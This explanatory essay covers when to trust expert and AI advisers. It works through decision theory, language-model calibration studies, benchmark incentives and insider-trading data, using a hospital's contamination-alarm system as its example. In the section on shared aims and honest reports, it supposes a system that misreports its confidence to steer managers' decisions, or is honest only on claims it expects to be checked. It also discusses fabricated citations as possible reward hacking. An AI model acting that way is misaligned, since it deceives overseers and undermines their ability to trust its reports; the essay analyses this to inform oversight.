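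The condition has to cover quantities because trusting an expert's probabilities is not enough for making decisions. In one example with three possible states of the world, the listener trusts the expert in the "at least t" sense about every proposition, even conditional on other propositions. A gamble pays 29 in one state, loses 3 in another and loses 13 in the third. Whatever the expert's credences turned out to be, it would accept the gamble, but the listener expects to lose 0.26. An overseer could therefore accept an adviser's probability for every outcome and still have reason to reject its recommendation.

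A two-state example from the same paper shows how total trust differs from Reflection. The managers again think contamination is 50% likely. The system is 90% confident of contamination if the pipes are contaminated, and 80% confident that they are clean if they are. The managers don't satisfy Reflection, because when they learn that the system's credence in contamination is 90%, they know the pipes are contaminated and go to 100%. But they do totally trust the system, because whichever answer it favors, they become at least as confident in that answer as it is.

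Now suppose that an outbreak would cost 10 units of harm and that closing the unit would prevent it. The average total harm depends on who decides:

| Harm from closing | Managers decide unaided | System decides | Managers decide after learning the system's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 9.5 | 5 | 5 | 4.75 |

If closing costs 4, for example, the managers would close the unit on their own, because keeping it open has an expected cost of 5. The system would close it only when the pipes were contaminated, which halves the average harm. Whatever closing costs, the system does at least as well as the unaided managers. But the managers do best when they hear the system's credence and decide for themselves, because they know the system is underconfident.

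### Two equivalent conditions

Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an expert if and only if you would let it make every decision for you, using its credences and your values, rather than decide unaided. They compare this to giving the expert power of attorney.

An example shows one half of the proof. Suppose total trust fails for some gamble because you expect it to pay only $90 when the expert values it at $100 or more. Suppose also that the expert never values it at between $95 and $100. If the expert chose between the gamble and a sure $95, the expert would take the gamble in exactly the cases where you expect $90. You would expect to do better by taking the $95 every time. So whenever total trust fails, there is some decision you would rather make yourself.

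Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert to be at least as accurate as you on every *strictly proper* score. A measure of accuracy is strictly proper if you always expect your own credence to score better than any other fixed number, so you can't expect to gain by misstating your credence. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between a credence and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false), where lower is better.

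A better average score on a benchmark is not enough to justify handing over decisions, because the adviser may still do badly at the threshold that matters for a particular decision. In a simplified version of another example from the paper, there is an 80% chance that the pipes are clean. The system's credence in contamination is 40% when they are clean and 100% when they are not. The managers' unaided credence is 20%. The system is more accurate by expected Brier score, with 0.128 against the managers' 0.16. But if an outbreak costs 10 and closing the unit costs 3, the system would close it every night at a cost of 3, while the managers would leave it open at an expected cost of 2. Total trust fails because the system's credence is always at least 40% and the managers' is only 20%.

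Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, gives a more direct proof that also helps explain why accuracy and good decisions go together. It uses Jason Konek's measure of inaccuracy, which adds up the losses on gambles that a set of credences would lead someone to wrongly accept and the missed gains on those it would lead them to wrongly refuse. Proper scores of this kind differ in how much weight they give each gamble. If an expert does at least as well as the listener on all of these scores, there is no set of decisions on which the listener would expect to do better alone.

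Dorst and colleagues also worked out which modest experts can deserve total trust. Each candidate's credences must be a weighted average of the credences it would have if it learned that it was the expert and the credences of the other candidates. The listener's credences must be an average of the candidates'. The system that was 90% confident of contamination passes, because 90% lies between the 100% it would reach on learning its own credence and the 20% it would have had if the pipes were clean. The anti-expert fails, because its 20% credence when the pipes are contaminated does not lie between the 100% it would reach on learning its own credence and the 80% it would have had if the pipes were clean.

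These proofs assume a finite number of possibilities. Weatherson examined three recent results about deference and found that none extends naturally to infinitely many possibilities. This limitation matters more for the philosophical question of what deference is than for a hospital, which can divide its possible futures into a finite list without losing much.

### Trusting an expert on one subject

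Few experts deserve trust on everything. A hospital might trust its system to judge whether there are bacteria in the water but not how much distress a move would cause the patients. *Local* total trust applies the same condition to only some questions, and it differs from Reflection even when the expert has no self-doubt.

The blog post *Local Trust*, which is based on the work of Dorst and colleagues, gives the example of a weather forecaster named Alice. You believe the following about her forecasts:

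| Alice's credence in rain | How often she has it | Chance of rain when she does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Before you hear her forecast, your credence in rain is 40%, the average of the last column weighted by the middle one. If she says 75%, your credence should become 70%, because she is slightly overconfident at that level, so you don't reflect her. But if you learn only that her credence is at least 75%, the days when she is certain offset her overconfidence, and the chance of rain is exactly 75%. The condition also holds at her other levels, so you totally trust her about rain.

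A bet that wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 72%. Without Alice's forecast, you would put the chance at 40%, decline the bet and gain nothing. Alice would accept whenever her forecast was 75% or 100%. She would lose an average of $2 on the 75% days but win $28 on the days when she was certain, for an average gain of $1.20 over all days. If you heard her forecast and then decided, you would accept only when she was certain, and your average gain would be $1.87. Letting Alice decide is therefore better than deciding without her forecast, but deciding for yourself after hearing it is better still.

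If she were too overconfident, you would do better to decline all her bets. For example, if it rained on only 60% of the days when she said 75%, her bets would lose an average of $2.13. Her forecasts would still be useful, but only if you corrected them first.

Hearing her forecast improves your expected Brier score over a hundred times as much as correcting it does. The score falls from 0.24 without her forecast to 0.1458 if you copy her credence, and to 0.1450 if you correct her 75% to 70%. The correction matters in the bet only because the break-even point lies between 70% and 75%.

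Your trust in Alice is local because it doesn't extend to questions about her own forecasts. Suppose the same bet counted only if she said 75%. She would want to take it, but you would not. She knows more about the weather, but you know more about how accurate her 75% forecasts are. An overseer who has kept good records of an AI system's past errors could be in the same position.

It is less certain that local trust justifies letting the expert make every decision on a subject. Dorst and colleagues proved that local trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own. They only conjecture that, if you have local trust in an expert, you will prefer to let the expert decide whenever the outcome depends on that subject alone.

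### Should advice replace your reasons or add to them?

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief should replace your own reasons. She supports this with the *track-record argument*, which she adapted from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose you are right about 70% of yes-or-no questions, an adviser is right about 90%, and your errors are independent. You will disagree on 34% of questions, and the adviser will be right on 79% of those. If you always accept the adviser's answer, you will be right 90% of the time, but if you side with yourself in a random half of the disagreements, you will be right only 80% of the time. Giving your own opinion some weight seems only to move your accuracy back towards 70%.

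The argument for replacing your probability with the expert's works if you cannot tell which of the expert's answers are wrong. Jennifer Lackey, who thinks you should weigh expert testimony alongside your other evidence, suggests deferring except when you are certain that the expert has made a mistake. Defenders of replacement can reply that if you can spot an expert's mistakes on some question, you are the better judge of that question and the expert was never your authority on it.

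You may know something the adviser doesn't without being the better judge overall. Suppose an engineer knows that a contractor flushed the hospital's pipes with disinfectant that afternoon, and the system has no record of it. The system may still be much better than the engineer at detecting bacteria. The best response is to give the system this information and ask again. If that is impossible, the engineer should estimate what the system would conclude with that information. This is risky too, because the engineer may think the disinfectant makes bacteria less likely, when a better judge would realise that it had disturbed the sensors and that the alarm is not evidence of bacteria.

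Alice's forecasts also show that you can improve on the forecasts of an adviser who is more accurate than you. She is better than you on every proper score, yet you will be more accurate if you use 70% when she says 75% than if you adopt her number. The track-record argument compares only accepting an answer with sometimes rejecting it. You can also treat the answer as evidence and ask how often it is right when the adviser gives it.

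Critics of replacement also object that it leads to blind trust. Suppose a doctor who has always given you excellent advice tells you to take 4,000 pills every hour. If the doctor's belief replaces your reasons, you seem obliged to take the pills. Zagzebski answers that you may ignore the advice, because you have better grounds for thinking the dose absurd than for thinking the doctor reliable. Lackey doubts that Zagzebski can give this answer, since you would need the very reasons that the doctor's advice has supposedly replaced to recognise the dose as absurd.

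A defender of replacement can say that the rule lets you choose between deferring to the doctor and no longer regarding the doctor as an authority. That seems right, but the rule doesn't specify when to do which, and the Bayesian models are better at that. Suppose you were 99% sure that the doctor was reliable and thought there was one chance in a million that anyone should take 4,000 pills an hour. Suppose also that an unreliable doctor would recommend it once in a hundred consultations. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, your credence in the advice should rise only to about 1%, and your trust in the doctor should fall from 99% to about 1%.

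A common compromise is to average the adviser's probability with your own, weighting the adviser's by how likely you think the adviser is to be the better judge. This works only if you use your trust in the adviser *after* hearing the claim. Managers who were 90% sure that their system always told the truth, and who thought contamination 1% likely, would put contamination at about 90% if they used their original trust as the weight. The Bovens–Hartmann model gave them 16%, because such an improbable alarm cuts their trust to 15%. Giving the system's claim a weight of 15% and their own 1% a weight of 85% produces the same 16%. The more they still trust the system after hearing its claim, the closer their probability should move to the system's.

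### Deferring to AI

Lange applies the dispute to what he calls *artificial epistemic authorities*, AI systems that are demonstrably more reliable than their users in some domain. He thinks some systems could qualify even if they have no beliefs, because authority depends on how well placed they are to provide reliable information. He rejects replacement for such systems, although the case for it looks especially strong because they don't get tired and can be more accurate than any human expert. He thinks the usual objections apply to AI with more force.

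One objection to deferring is that even a very good authority may not have considered everything its listener knows. Lange worries that an AI system's success rate will lead users to assume it has already taken their reasons into account. Deference can also trap people in a community with bad standards. An AI system may shape what its users see, and it lacks the hesitation, self-doubt and visible lapses in method that people use to recognise a failing human expert. A doctor who gives up their own medical reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis also has no reasons left.

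The second of these objections fits an image classifier better than a language model, which can express doubt and write out its reasoning. That helps users only if the doubt and reasoning are a good guide to the system's errors, which has to be tested. The assumption that the system has already considered one's reasons is the more practical worry. In the example of the disinfected pipes, the outcome depends on whether the engineer thinks to ask what information the system has.

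Lange's alternative treats an AI system's output as one reason among others, but in practice his rule is closer to replacement than that suggests. The user accepts the system's answer by default, except in the cases already described, such as a question outside the system's validated domain or evidence it plausibly did not consider. The rule does not allow for a small correction like the one from 75% to 70%, although a user who knew of a steady bias could make one and still trust the system.

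He claims three advantages for the rule. It gives experts a reason to maintain their skills, because they have to watch for exceptions. It supports human oversight on grounds of accuracy, without appealing to responsibility or autonomy. And it explains why it can be rational to distrust a system that has not shown itself to be reliable. The argument about oversight is convincing only where people can recognise the exceptions. If they raise too many false objections, their oversight will make the results worse, just as siding with yourself at random did in the track-record example.

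Lange thinks few current systems meet his standard, which requires sustained accuracy in a defined domain, continuing checks on reliability, and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. Narrow medical imaging systems come closest, if they have been through rigorous clinical validation and doctors can question odd results. The hospital's system doesn't meet the standard if nobody has established how often it raises false alarms.

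### Shared aims and honest reports

All these arguments assume that the expert reports its real credence and shares the listener's aims. Total trust relates your credences to the expert's, but an overseer sees only what the expert reports. The managers totally trust the credences of the system that was 90% confident of contamination when the pipes were contaminated and 20% confident when they were clean. But suppose its developers trained it to prevent infections regardless of the consequences, and it has learned to report 90% every night so that the managers will close the unit. Its report then gives them no evidence about the pipes, and they should stay at 50%, however informative its actual credences are.

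The managers could instead apply the condition to the system's reports. The theorems still hold if P stands for the probabilities the system states, whether or not it believes them. But evidence that the system is knowledgeable would no longer show that the condition was met. The managers would need evidence about what it reports when it has something to gain, which good results on tests where it had no reason to mislead them would not provide.

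Honest reports would not be enough to justify delegation either, because the power-of-attorney theorem assumes that the expert decides by the listener's values. A system that cared only about preventing infections could report its 20% truthfully and still, if allowed to decide, close the unit even when closing would do more harm than an outbreak. The managers would then have good reason to accept the system's probability but make the decision themselves.

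## How much does an AI's stated confidence tell you?

Even an honest adviser can be badly calibrated, so the hospital's managers should look up how often the system has been right when it stated 95% confidence, and use that figure instead.

### Reading a stated 95%

Suppose the hospital tried the system out before installing it, on 1,000 sets of readings from buildings where a laboratory had cultured the water. The pipes were contaminated in 200 cases. To keep the example short, the system states only four different probabilities:

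| Stated probability of contamination | Cases | Contaminated | Share contaminated | Likelihood ratio | Credence after, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 9.3 | 8.6% |
| 65% | 100 | 40 | 40% | 2.7 | 2.6% |
| 35% | 200 | 50 | 25% | 1.3 | 1.3% |
| 5% | 600 | 40 | 6.7% | 0.29 | 0.3% |

In the trial, when the system put the chance of contamination at 95%, the pipes were contaminated 70% of the time. If tonight's case is like those cases, the managers should read 95% as 70%. That figure comes from only a hundred cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 60% to 78%.

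Tonight's case may differ from the trial, however. One in five of the trial's buildings had contaminated pipes, while the managers think the chance in their own building is 1%. They can adjust for this difference with the likelihood ratio. The system said 95% in 35% of the contaminated cases (70 of 200) and 3.75% of the clean ones (30 of 800), so the ratio is 9.3, which raises their credence from 1% to 8.6%. A stated 95% can therefore justify a credence of 70% in a building like those in the trial but only about 9% in theirs. This calculation assumes that the system would say 95% equally often for contaminated pipes in both places, and equally often for clean ones.

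An overseer needs a separate accuracy record for each AI, because two AIs can state the same confidence and differ in how often they are right. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had AI models read values from images of charts and state their confidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time, but its confidence averaged only 89%. Each model gave 102 answers to variants of just 34 questions, so small differences mean little, but the 13-point gap in accuracy between GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini is too large to ignore.

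### How well calibrated are language models?

Researchers often summarise a calibration table in one number, the *expected calibration error*. This is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across all confidence levels, weighted by the number of cases at each level. A low average can hide large errors in the most confident claims, which are the ones most likely to lead to drastic action. The hospital's system has an expected calibration error of 8 points, but its 95% claims are off by 25 points.

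*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports how far models' confidence was off when they filled gaps in proofs, both on average and at the highest level of confidence. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had similar average errors of 12 or 13 points. At the highest level of confidence, GPT-5.2 was off by less than 1 point, Opus by 5 and Gemini by 12. The other models were severely overconfident at that level.

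In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), models answered 200 multiple-choice questions three times and gave each answer a probability from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.6 had a calibration error of about 6 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of about 12, although Gemini answered more questions correctly. The stated confidence of a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had little relationship to its accuracy, so an overseer would learn almost nothing from a 95% from that model.

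In these tests, models were asked to state their confidence as a number, but in ordinary use people often see only the wording of an answer. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) examined how five open-weight models, which anyone can download, worded their answers to 142 factual questions. Three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40% of the time, so a hedge is a reason for caution, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

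Sadi and colleagues also removed essential information from each question. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, their error rate rose from 39% to 52%. They hedged their wrong answers about as often as before (27% against 22%, a difference that could be chance), so their wording gave readers almost no warning that they were now guessing.

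### Do models know more than they state?

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers can use these probabilities as a second measure of the model's confidence, alongside the confidence it states in its text. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that either measure can be well calibrated when the other is not, and that users normally see only the text.

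It isn't clear which measure is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons disagree, and shows that the result can depend on how researchers compare the measures, even when the answers are identical. In machine translation, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found no significant correlation between the two measures, but stated confidence was on average at least as good as the other at identifying mistranslated words.

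Other evidence suggests models contain better information about their accuracy than they express. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, while their internal activity remains informative about their accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads a model's internal estimate of its accuracy and adjusts the stated confidence to match, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. A hospital with access to its model's internal activity might use such a method, but one that only receives text from a supplier could not. A hospital using the method would still need questions with known answers to check that the internal estimate was reliable.

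### Does training reward confident guessing?

Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and developers then train them further to be useful. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that pretraining should make a model's probabilities for different answers well calibrated on familiar kinds of questions, but that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred outputs, can break this calibration. This fits OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

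Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, blame the way developers score models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model then loses nothing by guessing, however unlikely it is to be right. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points. A model with probability p of being right expects to score

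p − (1 − p)L

if it answers and zero if it doesn't, so it should answer only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). A penalty of 1 point makes guessing worthwhile above 50%, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the other gave only partial credit. They propose stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust to the stakes.

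*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) tested four models on 4,326 factual questions, with and without a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The safeguard lowered Grok 4's accuracy from 49% to 36%, but raised its score from 0.02 to 0.21 when each error lost a point. A developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the instructions set stakes equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. They would have scored higher by never answering, so they were answering many questions on which their chance of being right was too low to justify answering at the stated stakes.

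Training experiments support part of the argument. *KARL* (2026) found that when only correct answers were rewarded, accuracy rose but the model stopped declining to answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewarded a model for being right or expressing uncertainty. The model then declined to answer 55% of the questions in one factual test, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%.

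The evidence is weaker for fabricated references. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared open-weight models at different stages of training and found that the fabrication rate rose from 4.8% before the later stages to 56.7% after them. Before collecting the data, Naboulsi predicted that the increase would be largest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it wasn't. Later training also teaches models to follow instructions, which could produce the same result if they always try to supply the references people request.

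*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that better incentives won't be enough because language models have no mechanism for detecting missing information. Its evidence is an experiment in which an external "Oracle" decided when a model was allowed to answer, and no false answers got through. This shows that a very good filter works, but it doesn't show that a model can't learn to filter its own answers. If the model in *Train for Truth* had been unable to detect missing information, it would have abstained at random, and its accuracy on the questions it answered would have stayed near 22%.

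Wei Xing, in an essay for The Conversation, accepts that incentives matter but doubts they will change, because users want confident answers and a model needs more computation to work out whether it is sure than to guess. This objection is weaker for a hospital, which can pay for some extra computation and would lose far more from a false alarm than a consumer would from a wrong trivia answer.

### Confidence on hard questions

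*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested calibration on unsolved problems. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The model gave a probability of success for each, then worked on them for almost three weeks with web search, computation and other copies of itself as reviewers. The researchers checked its solutions with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. They excluded 13 problems that were already solved or had no clear formulation.

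| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of the remaining 87 problems. It solved nine, which is a remarkable mathematical achievement but far below the forecast. It often treated a plausible way of simplifying a problem as a complete proof.

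The model's probabilities were still useful for ranking problems. If you picked one solved and one unsolved problem at random, the solved one would have the higher probability about 71% of the time. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use these numbers to choose where to start, but shouldn't expect an "80%" problem to be solved. Even the corrected figure of 37.5% is based on three successes in eight attempts, so the true rate could be from about 14% to 69%.

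The model was predicting its own success rather than whether a conjecture was true, so the figures don't transfer directly to a claim about bacteria. It also chose the problems itself and was more likely to include ones it wrongly thought were easy, which would have increased its overconfidence. An adviser that searches thousands of possible faults and reports only the ones it is most confident about is prone to overconfidence for the same reason.

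### From checkable questions to the rest

All these measurements come from questions whose answers somebody could eventually check, but an overseer needs to know how far to trust the adviser on questions nobody can check. Suppose the hospital's system has raised 100 alarms at 95% confidence, and the hospital has checked 60 of them and found 42 correct. The share of all 100 alarms that were correct could be anywhere from 42%, if all the unchecked ones were false, to 82%, if all of them were true. The managers can't infer anything about the other 40 from the checked alarms unless they assume that the two groups are similar.

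That assumption is easiest to justify if the hospital chose at random which alarms to check, because the checked and unchecked alarms then differ only by chance. If the hospital relies instead on earlier alarms whose cultures have come back, it must also assume that neither the system nor the building has changed much since.

To rely on an AI's stated confidence in a claim that nobody can ever check, an overseer would need some reason to think that whatever makes the claim uncheckable doesn't also make the AI more likely to be wrong. The overseer can get indirect evidence by setting aside the hardest checkable questions, predicting the AI's accuracy on them from its accuracy on the easier ones, and seeing how far off the prediction is.

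Such a prediction can fail badly, as Sánchez's other experiment shows. Models answered questions about invented financial documents, and each question required two to five linked look-ups. GPT-5.6-sol was right every time with two look-ups, 93% of the time with three, 76% with four and 67% with five, even when it received only the relevant documents. Someone who could check only the simplest questions would have expected near-perfect answers to the rest. They could not have spotted the errors from the models' confidence, which according to Sánchez was the same for right and wrong answers.

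Calibration is also worse on unfamiliar subjects. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one confidence measure had a calibration error of 17.6 points on familiar kinds of questions and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Training the model to be better calibrated reduced these errors to 9.7 and 18.2, but the error on unfamiliar questions was still nearly twice as large. An overseer who had measured calibration only on familiar questions would have trusted the model too much on unfamiliar ones, both before and after the training.

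The kind of task may matter as much as the subject. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Such a gap probably arises because developers can train a model on millions of problems that a computer can mark, but have much less feedback on work that needs expert judgement. If so, a system's record will be best on questions whose answers are easy to check, where an overseer has the least need to rely on that record.

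Their argument counts more against the hospital system's recommendation than against its claim about the pipes. A claim can be uncheckable without being open-ended. The water either contains bacteria or it doesn't, so a good record on similar questions is relevant even if nobody can culture a sample tonight. Whether to close the unit depends on many considerations that no laboratory test can settle, so a record of detecting bacteria is much weaker evidence about that decision. Poor performance on open-ended tasks would do less harm if the models' confidence fell too, but the results on open conjectures suggest that their confidence may not fall nearly enough.

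The extrapolation also fails if an adviser can tell which of its claims someone will check and is careful or honest only about those.

### When the check is worse than the adviser

A calibration record also depends on the answers used to score it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from experts in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and each has an answer that is easy to verify but hard to guess. With web search and the ability to run code, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 each. The one it missed, which no other model solved either, was to find an equation that generates a given curve.

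Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected those errors, all of these answers turned out to be right.

Errors in the answer key matter more as the adviser improves. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time and the key is wrong on 6.5% of questions. If their errors are independent and they never give the same wrong answer, the model will appear to be right only 92% of the time. When the two disagree, the model will be right about three quarters of the time, so an overseer who sided with the key would usually be wrong.

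Agreement between human markers doesn't rule this out. The two markers in the study by Sadi and colleagues agreed on 92.5% of the answers they both marked for correctness. But both had broken the marking rules by counting requests for clarification as wrong answers rather than abstentions, and the researchers had to change 247 labels. The hospital's cultures could also miss some bacteria, in which case the hospital would record some true alarms as false and trust the system too little.

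Re-examining only the disagreements can raise the adviser's score but will never catch a mistake that the adviser and the key share. The hospital should therefore repeat some of the cultures that confirmed an alarm as well as some that contradicted one. Disagreements are still a good place to start, since they show people where to look. The physicists understood the calculations, so they could find their own errors once Astra's answers had pointed to them. The hospital's managers can have a disputed sample cultured again, but they have no similar way to find out who is wrong if the dispute is about a pattern in the sensor data that nobody can interpret.

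## What do outsiders gain by following company insiders' trades?

Stock markets provide a long record of people acting on signals whose reasons they could not examine. A company's directors and senior managers usually know more about it than outsiders do. US law requires them to disclose their trades in its shares, but not their reasons for trading. The share price later shows how well timed each trade was, even if no outsider copied it.

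### What the filings disclose

A company's officers and directors, and anyone who owns more than 10% of a class of its shares, must report their trades to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 4. The form gives the number of shares, the price and a code for the type of transaction, and is due within two business days. In an example from the law firm Perkins Coie, an executive who places an order on a Monday morning must file by 10 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday. Until 2002, insiders had until the tenth day of the month after the trade. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) extended the duty to directors and officers of many foreign companies with shares registered in the US, from March 18, 2026.

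Someone who copies an insider's purchase may not know what kind of purchase it was, because the code for a purchase in the filings covers private deals as well as purchases on the open market. In *Insider Purchases Far Below the 52-Week High*, Zhao (2026) checked 50 purchases at small companies against the original filings. In 27 cases the filing did not show where the purchase took place, and in two the insider had bought shares that the company was selling to raise money.

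### Routine and opportunistic traders

Insiders often trade for reasons that have nothing to do with the company's prospects. They may sell shares to buy a house, or buy some every year when their bonus arrives. In *Decoding Inside Information*, Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski (2012) used US filings from 1986 to 2007 to look for a way to exclude these trades in advance.

Their rule uses only the dates of past trades. They considered insiders who had traded in each of the previous three years, and classed those who had traded in the same calendar month in all three as *routine* and the rest as *opportunistic*. They did this at the start of each year, then tracked what happened after the insiders' later trades. Routine traders made about 55% of the trades. The rule seems to work as intended, since routine trades made up 58% of purchases in the quarter after a company's financial year ended, when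 many companies grant shares, compared with 38% in other quarters.

Each month, Cohen and colleagues formed a portfolio that held the stocks opportunistic insiders had just bought and bet against the ones they had just sold. They did the same for routine insiders. The table shows the average monthly *abnormal return*, which is the return beyond what market movements and standard risk factors predict:

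| Insiders followed | Larger companies count for more | All companies count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 0.82% | 1.80% |
| Routine | −0.20% | 0.43% |

The 0.82% comes to almost 10% a year. Neither figure for routine trades is statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. Returns after opportunistic trades kept building for about six months and did not reverse. If prices had moved only because followers were copying the insiders, those moves would probably have reversed.

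An example from the 2010 version of *Decoding Inside Information* shows why the rule works. At a firm the paper calls Moonburst, one insider sold shares in every one of 30 months. Those sales had a likelihood ratio of 1, because this insider sold regardless of what was about to happen. The chief financial officer sold in only two of the months, and the stock fell by 11.9% and 10% in the months that followed. This example is extreme, but it shows how an outsider can learn that a signal carries no information without knowing anything about the company. The hospital could look for similar routines in its system's alarms. If they come on the first Monday of every month, the managers can ignore them. A weakness of this method is that an insider could build up a routine on purpose to disguise an informed trade.

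Opportunistic trades by insiders who lived in the same state as the company's headquarters best predicted how much news about the company would appear in the following month. Those by chief executives, finance chiefs and chairmen predicted it no better than other opportunistic trades. The local, less senior traders tended to have been with the company for longer, and to come from companies that were poorly governed, made many products or operated in few states. Zhao found a somewhat different pattern in returns at small companies between 2018 and 2024. Purchases by finance chiefs did better than the rest, but purchases by chief executives did not.

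### From an average return to a credence

To turn an average return into a credence, an outsider needs to know how widely returns vary. Suppose that a single stock's abnormal return over a month follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%. Without any signal the average is zero, so the stock has a 50% chance of beating its benchmark. If an opportunistic trade raises the average to 0.82%, then

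P(stock beats its benchmark) = Φ(0.82 / 10) ≈ 53%

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. The likelihood ratio is 53.3 / 46.7, or about 1.14. The hospital's managers would need a ratio of 1,881 to share their system's confidence.

The 53% is uncertain because the 0.82% behind it has a 95% confidence interval of 0.07% to 1.57%, even after about two decades of data. Those limits convert to 50.3% and 56%. The 0.82% also combines purchases and sales. In regressions that separate the two, Cohen and colleagues estimate that an opportunistic purchase adds 0.57 to 0.90 percentage points to the next month's return, depending on the comparison. Those estimates convert to 52% to 54%.

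Real returns do not follow a bell curve exactly. For the 2,033 purchases in Zhao's data for 2024, the average abnormal return over 30 trading days was 3.3% and the standard deviation was 21.7%. The formula predicts that 56% of the stocks would beat the benchmark, but only about 54% did, because a few very large gains pulled up the average.

The update depends on the return relative to the spread of returns, so a large return may warrant only a modest update. On the first trading day after the filing, stocks farthest below their highest price of the past year had an average abnormal return of 4.13%, compared with 0.86% for those nearest their high. The first group's return was nearly five times as large, but its stocks were also about three times as volatile. Relative to each stock's own daily volatility, the reaction was only 2.5 times as large. Stocks beat their benchmark that day in 68%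 of cases in the first group and 57% in the second. Both figures are above 53%, probably because less unrelated news arrives in a day than in a month.

Unrelated news limits how much any insider's trade can reveal about a stock's return. Suppose an insider knows for certain that the company will soon announce something that will raise its share price by 2%. With a monthly spread of 10%, the stock would still beat its benchmark only 58% of the time, because of other news the insider can't foresee. A 53% chance therefore means that insiders know little about whether the stock will beat its benchmark, though they may know a lot about the company. The hospital's claim is about the present state of its pipes, so a system that could detect bacteria would justify a much larger update than any insider's trade. But the managers can't infer that the system can detect bacteria just because it has access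 to more information than they do.

A weak signal can still be valuable to someone who uses it often. If an investor holds 100 such stocks in equal amounts and their abnormal returns are independent, the spread of the average falls from 10% to 1%. The chance that the group beats its benchmark is then about 79%. The hospital can't spread its risk this way when it makes one decision about one unit.

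### Purchases, sales and groups of insiders

Insiders have many reasons to sell and fewer to buy, especially as their salaries already depend on the company. A sale should therefore have a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than a purchase. Jeng, Metrick and Zeckhauser, in *Estimating the Returns to Insider Trading*, found that insiders' purchases earned abnormal returns of more than 6% a year, while their sales earned no significant abnormal returns. These are the insiders' own returns, which a follower who buys later may not match. The market also seems to react more to purchases than to sales. In Zhao's study of trades filed after the market closed, purchases led to an average abnormal return the next day of 5.14% for the stocks farthest below their high and 1.38% for those nearest it. For sales, the figures were −0.10% and −0.31%.

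Cohen and colleagues argue that sales look uninformative only because so many are routine. In their regressions, opportunistic sales were associated with a return 0.78 percentage points lower the next month, while routine sales made almost no difference. They conclude that insiders who trade opportunistically know about coming news.

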